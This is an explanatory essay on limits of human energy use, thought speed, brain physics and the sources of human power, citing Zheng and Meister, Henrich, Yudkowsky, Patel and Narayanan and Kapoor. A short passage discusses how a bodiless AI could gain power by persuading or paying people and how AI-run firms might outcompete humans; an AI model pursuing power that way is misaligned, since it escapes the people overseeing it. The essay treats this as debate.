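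The researchers proposed that the gut can't absorb much more than 2.5 times the energy a person uses at rest. A runner who uses 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest could therefore absorb about 4,000. If she used 6,000, she would have to get the other 2,000 from her own body. A kilogram of body fat supplies roughly 7,700 kilocalories, so 10 kg would last her about 38 days. With determination, she could exceed the limit for a month but not for a year.

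Andrew Best and colleagues tested the predicted ceiling on long-term energy use in 2025 with 14 elite runners, cyclists and triathletes. During races lasting several days, some of them burned energy at six or seven times their resting rate. Over periods of up to a year, the average was about 2.4 times. A study of 14 people can't prove that nobody can stay above the ceiling, and the athletes might have trained less for other reasons, such as injuries or jobs. Still, they were unusually willing to suffer, and their average was close to the predicted figure. If the explanation is right, their intestines limit how much energy they can use over a year.

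### Ten bits a second

People can't think as fast as they like either, and psychologists have tried to measure their speed. The usual unit is the bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among eight takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that people's reaction times rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of options. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains this by saying that people gain information at a constant rate. If each doubling of the options adds a fifth of a second, for example, the rate is five bits a second.

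Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected such measurements for many activities and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

English carries only about one bit per character, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because it is very predictable. After "elephan", for example, the final "t" adds almost no information. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. A random letter of the alphabet carries 4.7 bits, so a typist who managed only two a second would still produce about 9 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next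 second, which corresponds to about 10 bits (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

| Activity | Bits a second, from Zheng and Meister |
|---|---|
| Memorising a string of 1s and 0s (world record) | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (world record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

So "about 10" covers anything from 5 to 50. Zheng and Meister think this range hardly matters compared with the amount of information that comes in through the senses. A light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has 6 million of them, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion. The typist uses roughly one in every hundred million of those bits.

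The Rubik's cube suggests that slow fingers don't explain the typist's result. The American champion Tommy Cherry inspected a cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in a little over 7. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds while hardly needing to move his hands quickly. Because inspection and turning happened one after the other, we can divide the total time between them. Inspection took 43% and turning took 57%. Faster inspection or faster turning would have improved his time, so neither alone limited it.

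The comparison with the senses is less fair, because Zheng and Meister count everything the eye could transmit but only the parts of a person's behaviour that matter to the task. They ignore how hard the typist hits each key, because it doesn't change the text. For a pianist, they would have to include it, because how hard she plays is part of the music. They also leave out activities such as dancing, where it would be difficult to say which movements matter.

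The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher figure. He and Andrew Pruszynski published this argument in 2025 as *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. But Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks and memories, and Zheng and Meister's evidence is mostly about those. Their figure is a reasonable estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices, but a bad one of how much the nervous system does while they make them.

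Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* raises the possibility that the mind limits the body, contrary to the old picture of a quick mind held back by a slow body. Recording 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each group, would produce about 465 bits a second, far more than anyone seems able to choose deliberately. Many of those combinations of positions would make a person fall over, so the figure measures what we could record rather than what a body could usefully do. Still, a woman who can write with either hand can't compose two different letters at once.

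### Whether a faster connection would help

Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink, which makes brain implants, should solve a "bandwidth problem", because communicating through fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate at about 10 bits a second with an implant, and that he could just as well use a telephone. They think people overestimate how much they are thinking because they could have any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second, and this feels like having them all.

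That claim about binding limits depends on whose limits we mean. The man with ALS who speaks through an implant at 56 words a minute conveys just under 5 bits a second, by the same calculation used for the typist, so a better device might still double his speed. Simpler devices fall much further short. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people hitting targets managed about 5 to 6 bits a second with a mouse and less than half a bit with a brain-computer interface. That difference is not evidence that they thought more slowly when using the interface.

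Angle, whose company Paradromics also makes brain implants and so has a stake in the answer, adds that a device may need to record a lot of data to extract a little information. A speed camera, for example, must take a sharp picture to read a number plate that is only a few characters long. He agrees with Zheng and Meister that a computer that describes the scene in words would probably help a blind person more than an implant that produces 100 tiny flashes of light. But he thinks engineers should also keep working on implants that restore sight. A blind person may still want to see her children's faces, even if words can give her all the information she needs to cross a room.

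Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, expects faster interfaces to bring diminishing returns for people whose hands and voices work. More electrodes can reduce errors and shorten the delay between an intention and its effect, but the user still has to form the next intention. She also has to confirm that she meant to say a word the device picked up, because people think of words they decide not to say. Jiang notes that all existing estimates come from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster stream of thought might exist that nobody has measured. Results from memory contests make this less likely. Contestants who memorise 1s and 0s study them for 5 minutes and then have 15 minutes to reproduce them, so slow output should hardly hold them back, but even the record holder took in only about 5 bits a second.

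### The brain's own physical limits

Mental limits are physical too. The brain makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the energy they spend at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. For the runner who uses 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest, that is 320 kilocalories a day, or about 15 watts. Communication uses four fifths of the energy in the cortex.

Faster signals would take more energy. An axon is the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling the width doubles the energy used and raises the speed by only about 40%. If that pattern continued, doubling the speed would take about four times the energy. Thicker axons also take up more space, which pushes neurons farther apart, so signals have to travel farther.

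Making axons thinner to fit more of them in causes a different problem, because thin axons are more prone to false signals. A neuron fires when tiny protein gates in its membrane open, and heat alone can open one. A thick axon has so many gates that one accidental opening makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single gate can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Laughlin told Scientific American for *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the article, that he expects diminishing returns from bigger or denser brains rather than a hard limit like the speed of light.

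These constraints help to explain why brains aren't larger or faster, but not obviously why people think at 10 bits a second. *Vision* (2025), which puts the amount of visual information people can recognise at about 40 bits a second, attributes the bottleneck to the energy that neural computation uses. But Zheng and Meister point out that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, and the whole brain has 86 billion neurons. It already powers far more capacity than deliberate thought appears to use. That leaves the question of why people follow one train of thought at a time when their eyes deal with a million points at once. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about this. He and Zheng suggest that brains first evolved to steer an animal through the water, and an animal can go in only one direction at a time.

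Some limits belong to neither the mind nor the muscles. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* simulates animals regaining their balance after a push. If the animal corrects its posture by responding to what it senses, the fastest recovery takes about

t = 239 × M^0.22 milliseconds

where M is its mass in kilograms. For an animal weighing 70 kg, that is about 0.6 seconds. In all but the largest animals, the delay in the nerves set this limit, and the muscles had force to spare. An animal that could launch the right movement without waiting for feedback would need only about half as long. So if the boulder rolls suddenly and the woman loses her footing, stronger legs may not save her, and she won't have time to think of anything.

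## Whether human power comes from brains, hands or culture

Many other animals are faster and stronger than humans, but only humans have dug tunnels through the Alps and walked on the Moon. The usual explanation is that people are cleverer. If that is right, a weak body may not matter much in the long run.

### From intelligence to power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave a vivid version of this argument in 2007 in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped to found.) It has four steps:

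1. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree and far too big to handle DNA.
2. Their descendants came to outdo every other species, even at things no claw could do, such as melting metal and altering DNA.
3. The brain made the difference, because it can search through possible courses of action and find one that works.
4. So a weak body doesn't limit a sufficiently intelligent species for long.

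Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" to mean whatever human brains have that other animals' brains lack, including social skill. When people object that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that guns exist because of intelligence. When others say that success also takes charisma, he replies that charisma comes from the brain too. This broad definition makes step 3 easier to accept but less informative, because the step no longer specifies which of the brain's abilities mattered.

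Yudkowsky also concludes that an AI could affect the world over the internet without a robot body. He says a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is among the feats that sound impossible when someone promises them all at once. Anthropic's Claude model has since proved the hypothesis, according to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

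Digging a tunnel requires hands, unlike proving a theorem. An AI without a body would have to persuade or pay people to dig it, or use machines that people had built, so it would still rely on other bodies. Human history can't show how far intelligence would get with no hands available, because humans have always had them.

### Whether hands made people clever

The Greek philosopher Anaxagoras, in the fifth century BCE, held that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. We know this from Aristotle, who argued in *On the Parts of Animals* that humans have hands because they are the most intelligent. He reasoned that nature gives each tool to the animal that can use it, just as a sensible person gives a flute to someone who already plays.

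Fossil evidence supports Anaxagoras on the order of events. Lucy, an early relative of humans who lived in Ethiopia about 3.2 million years ago, walked upright, which left her hands free. Her brain was about a third the size of a modern human's. The oldest known stone tools are of a similar age, so toolmaking probably began before brains grew much.

Still, the order alone doesn't show that hands caused brains to grow. Chimpanzees have hands too, and their brains have stayed small. Aristotle's point about the flute is partly right, though he was wrong that nature distributes tools. Natural selection would favour a more precise thumb only in animals that could make use of it. Each improvement in the hand could then have made a better brain more useful, and vice versa.

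Early humans also had physical advantages that Yudkowsky's first step leaves out. One is throwing. In 2013 the anthropologist Neil Roach and his colleagues filmed athletes throwing baseballs and found that the human shoulder stores energy like a catapult. As the arm swings back, it stretches tendons and ligaments, which then snap the arm forward. A male chimpanzee can throw at about 30 km an hour, whereas a good 12-year-old pitcher can reach about 95. The energy of a stone is

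E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed, so the child's stone hits about ten times as hard.

Throwing also takes a good brain, because the catapult in the shoulder would be of little use for hunting if the thrower couldn't time the release. In 1983 the neurobiologist William Calvin calculated that to hit a rabbit four metres away, a thrower has to let go within a window of about 11 milliseconds, which shrinks to about 1.4 milliseconds at eight metres.

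Sweating is another advantage. Evaporating a litre of sweat removes about 2.4 million joules of heat. If a runner sweats 1.5 litres an hour and all of it evaporates, she loses heat at

1.5 × 2,400,000 ÷ 3,600 = 1,000 watts

which is roughly as fast as running produces it. Most large mammals cool themselves mainly by panting, which is hard to do at a gallop. In 2004 the biologist Dennis Bramble and the anthropologist Daniel Lieberman proposed that early humans evolved to run long distances, perhaps to chase prey until it overheated. Critics replied that very few people hunt this way. But in 2024 Eugène Morin and Bruce Winterhalder published a collection of nearly 400 historical reports of such hunts from many parts of the world.

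This is easy to overstate. Horses sweat as well. Runners have raced against riders in a Welsh hill race of about 35 km since 1980, and no runner won until 2004. A hunter also needs more than stamina, because an antelope soon runs out of sight and he has to work out from its tracks where it went.

People did lose some strength. In 2017 Matthew O'Neill and his colleagues estimated that chimpanzee muscle produces about 1.35 times as much force and power as the same amount of human muscle, a much smaller difference than popular legend claims. The main reason for the difference is that about two thirds of a chimpanzee's muscle fibres are fast fibres, while human leg muscles consist mostly of slow fibres, which are weaker in a sprint but tire more slowly.

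A smaller gut may also have allowed the brain to grow. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler pointed out that both organs use a lot of energy and that the human gut is only about 60% as large as we would expect in a primate of our size. They suggested that a richer diet allowed the gut to shrink, which freed energy for a larger brain. However, when Ana Navarrete and her colleagues compared 100 species of mammal in 2011, they found no tendency for those with larger brains to have smaller guts.

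Comparing species is a weak test, since species differ in so many ways at once. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues came closer to one of Woodward's interventions by breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains. In 2013 they reported that the large-brained fish learned better but had smaller guts and fewer offspring. So the trade-off can happen, at least in guppies. Humans may meet their brains' energy needs partly by using more energy overall. In 2016 Herman Pontzer and his colleagues found that people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees do, after adjusting for body size.

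### A human mind in a dolphin's body

Suppose that a million years ago a group of dolphins had been born with human minds. They wouldn't need bigger heads, because a bottlenose dolphin's brain is already somewhat heavier than ours. These dolphins could talk, plan hunts, learn the currents and teach their young. Some real dolphins in Western Australia wear sponges on their beaks for protection while they search the seabed for fish, and they learn this from their mothers. The cleverer of the imagined dolphins might even lever up small rocks with a stick held in their jaws.

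They would probably not get much further. Fire doesn't burn under water, so they would have no cooking, pottery or metal. They might scratch a few marks on a rock, but without fingers they would struggle to write at length, and their mathematics would largely be limited to what they could remember. Even if they thought of the lever and understood exactly why it works, they would never have an iron bar to use as one.

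Yudkowsky could reply that this only shows a lack of imagination. Nobody watching early humans would have predicted the Moon landings, and perhaps the dolphins would tame octopuses and use their arms. That's a fair warning against being too sure, but it applies to any creature in any body, however helpless, so it gives no reason to think the dolphins would succeed.

### Know-how that people inherit

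Neither brains nor hands can explain why people today can do so much more than their distant ancestors, because both have stayed much the same. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, point out that human biology hasn't changed significantly in 40,000 years. Nobody could smelt iron or write for most of that time.

The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich attribute human power to culture, meaning what people learn from one another. Each generation inherits its predecessors' techniques and adds a few improvements, until the techniques are better than anything one person could have invented. Many people who use a technique don't know why it works. In the Amazon, for example, people scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter cassava over several days. This removes most of the cyanide, but someone who skipped a step might not fall ill for years, so she would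 be unlikely to discover on her own that the step mattered.

Henrich's best-known evidence is the fate of explorers who ran out of supplies in places where other people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. After Burke drove the Yandruwandha away, the explorers gathered and prepared nardoo themselves. Wills wrote in his diary that he was eating plenty of it and growing weaker. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had probably skipped preparation steps that remove it. Burke and Wills died within days of each other. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party arrived.

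This shows that three intelligent adults could fail to work out in a few weeks what their neighbours had learned as children. But the men were also exhausted and short of other food, so the nardoo may not have caused the deaths. And King didn't have to master the recipe, because his hosts fed him.

In 2004 Henrich described how know-how might grow or decay even if nobody's brain changes. Suppose that each generation has N learners, who all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better, by luck or ingenuity. The average skill then changes in each generation by

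β(ln N + 0.577) − α

where α is how much skill a typical learner loses in copying, β is how widely the results vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. Here are some examples with invented values:

| Learners (N) | Loss in copying (α) | Variation (β) | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 3,000 | 7 | 1 | +1.6 |
| 300 | 7 | 1.2 | +0.5 |

In the second row, the skill improves only because more people are trying to learn it, which makes an unusually good copy more likely. In the third, the group is small but its members are more inventive. The effects of population and inventiveness multiply, so we can't divide the credit between them, just as we can't divide it between the woman's arms and the lever.

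Real societies only roughly fit the idea that larger populations have more technology. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with more people had more kinds of fishing equipment, but they compared only ten societies. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and other critics argued that the evidence from elsewhere doesn't support a general link between population and technology. People may also give up a tool because they no longer need it, rather than because they have forgotten how to make it.

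### Toddlers and apes

If people depend so heavily on learning from others, they should be unusually good at it from an early age. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same problems to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical problems included keeping track of a hidden reward, judging quantities and using a stick to get something that was out of reach. The social ones included copying a demonstrated solution and following someone's gaze.

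| Average correct answers | Physical problems | Social problems |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees at the physical problems, which counts against the idea that humans simply have more intelligence of every kind. They did about twice as well at the social ones. But the children had an advantage because the demonstrator was human, and an ape might be less interested in copying a human than in copying another ape. Most of the apes were also older than the children, whose physical reasoning still had years to develop.

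Those who credit the brain can reply that culture needs a special kind of brain. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their baby son, Donald, so that two different brains developed in roughly the same culture. Gua quickly learned to use a spoon and open doors, but she never spoke. This was partly because of her throat, so her failure to speak is weaker evidence about her brain than it seems. Donald, however, began to copy Gua's barks when he wanted food. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months.

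Henrich agrees that humans have special brains. He thinks that as useful know-how accumulated, people who were better at learning it left more descendants, so culture helped to shape the brain it depends on. If so, it would be a mistake to credit only one of the two with human power. How much brains explain depends on who is being compared. They explain much of the difference in ability between the Kelloggs' son Donald and Gua, the chimpanzee raised with him, but very little of the difference between Donald and a boy born 40,000 years earlier, who would have learned to drive a car if he had grown up in the Kelloggs' house.

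### Authority and cooperation

King survived because people were willing to help him. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks most power comes from other people in this way. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he begins with a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But if intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, and physicists don't run the world.

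According to Patel, people become powerful when others trust them or accept their authority, and therefore cooperate. An American president has power because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that trust and authority are in the brain, like charisma, and that money exists only because humans believe in it. But the beliefs that give a president power are mostly in other people's brains, so he loses command of the army when he leaves office even though his own brain has not changed.

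*AI is not normal technology* (2026) answers Patel by pointing out that powerful people hire the physicists. It concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, since a person also needs goals and courage. Intelligence does seem necessary, because no ruler could build a bomb without somebody who understood how. But rulers use money or authority to hire physicists, so the example also supports Patel.

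Another reason not to conclude too much from the fact that physicists don't run the world is that nearly everyone who competes for high office has a normal human brain. Differences in intelligence among them therefore can't explain much about who wins, although a chimpanzee would do very badly in an election. Similarly, knowing about levers explained none of the differences within the group where everybody knew about them.

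Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented a high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does. Patel takes this to mean that intelligent people benefit those around them, for example by cooperating and saving more. Rich countries may also score higher because they have better schools and healthier children.

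Patel is mainly interested in what this implies for AI. He expects firms run by AI to win through ordinary competition rather than because a single system outthinks everyone. One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that a physicist and a politician have to work together to combine their different talents, whereas thousands of copies of one AI might have both.

### Whether technology or intelligence makes people powerful

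The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate power from intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and say that people are powerful because of their technology, not their intelligence. As evidence, they note that modern humans are biologically very similar to their ancestors but have far more knowledge and better tools, and can now alter the planet's climate.

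*AI is not normal technology* asks where the technology came from, if not from intelligence. Yudkowsky makes much the same reply about guns, and it's a good one. Somebody had to think of each improvement, even if it was small and she had learned the rest from her parents. But the reply doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they compare people now with people long ago, who could reason as well as we can, while their critic compares a world that has inventors with one that doesn't.

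Narayanan and Kapoor also say that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. Their critic objects that this is true only because they count any improvement in the program as an improvement in the person using it. In chess, a strong player working with a computer could for some years beat the computer alone, but by about 2013, according to *AI is not normal technology*, the human partner had become useless. It is natural to call moving a boulder the woman's achievement, because her iron bar never moved one without her. But a chess program can win without its partner, so calling the win an extension of his ability credits him for doing very little. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, but they think few real tasks are like it, because speed seldom matters so much elsewhere.

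### Whether some truths are beyond human minds

None of these sources of power would help people understand something that human minds can't grasp at all. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there are such things. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping it, as a dog's can't extend to prime numbers. In Boudry and colleagues' summary, his argument goes like this:

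1. People understand something by breaking it into simple parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine.
2. Consciousness isn't a combination of brain parts of this kind, although it is perfectly natural.
3. So humans will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, even if another sort of mind could.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite mind has a structure, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". The psychologist Steven Pinker added that our ancestors didn't need to understand the whole universe to have children, so natural selection would not have favored a brain that could.

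Boudry and colleagues reply that McGinn runs together two kinds of failure. People might be unable to find the correct theory of something, or they might find it and be unable to get an intuitive grasp of it. A tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, shows the difference. A cube in n dimensions has

2ⁿ corners and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges

so an ordinary cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, and a tesseract has 16 and 32. Anyone can work this out, though probably nobody can picture a tesseract as they picture a box. Much of what McGinn says about consciousness, such as that it is "numbingly difficult to make sense of", concerns the second kind of failure. Physicists say similar things about quantum mechanics, yet its predictions are extremely accurate.

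McGinn also seems to have a single unaided brain in mind. No one can see ultraviolet light, but people have built instruments that detect it. The whole climate is too complex for one scientist to work out mentally, but many scientists with computers can model it together. Boudry and colleagues imagine aliens who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never understand curved space, because their brains had evolved for medium-sized objects in weak gravity. The aliens would have been right about how the brains evolved, but people with those brains later learned to understand curved space.

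This example is less reassuring than it looks, because we can list the mysteries that people have solved but not those that nobody has been able to notice, which makes past success a biased sample. Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, reports Daniel Dennett's answer that a dog can't even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime, whereas people can understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. That weakens the comparison with dogs, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee that anyone can answer it. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop. People understand that question, but no tool that works by following rules will give them a procedure that answers it in every case.

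Boudry and colleagues also want anyone who calls a problem unsolvable to show that no possible combination of tools and collaborators could help. That demand is too strong, because nobody could meet it without knowing every future invention. It's still reasonable to ask McGinn for more evidence than he gives. He says we can't understand consciousness, but he would have to know a good deal about it to know that it can't be a combination of brain parts.

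If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to slow as each advance takes more effort than the last, rather than stop suddenly. One reason is that a person's time is limited. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimated for deliberate thought, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 17 billion bits in 80 years, or roughly 2 gigabytes. Reading may be several times faster, but a theory could still be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. A large group could divide it up and use it, though no member would understand the whole.

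People can also improve their intuitive grasp by building one analogy on another. Isaac Newton explained how planets stay in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop so fast that it never lands. Anyone who has thrown a stone can follow this analogy, though the dolphins with human minds would have to start from something other than throwing. Ernest Rutherford later pictured the atom as a small solar system, with electrons circling the nucleus like planets. Physicists replaced his picture after it had helped them find a better one.
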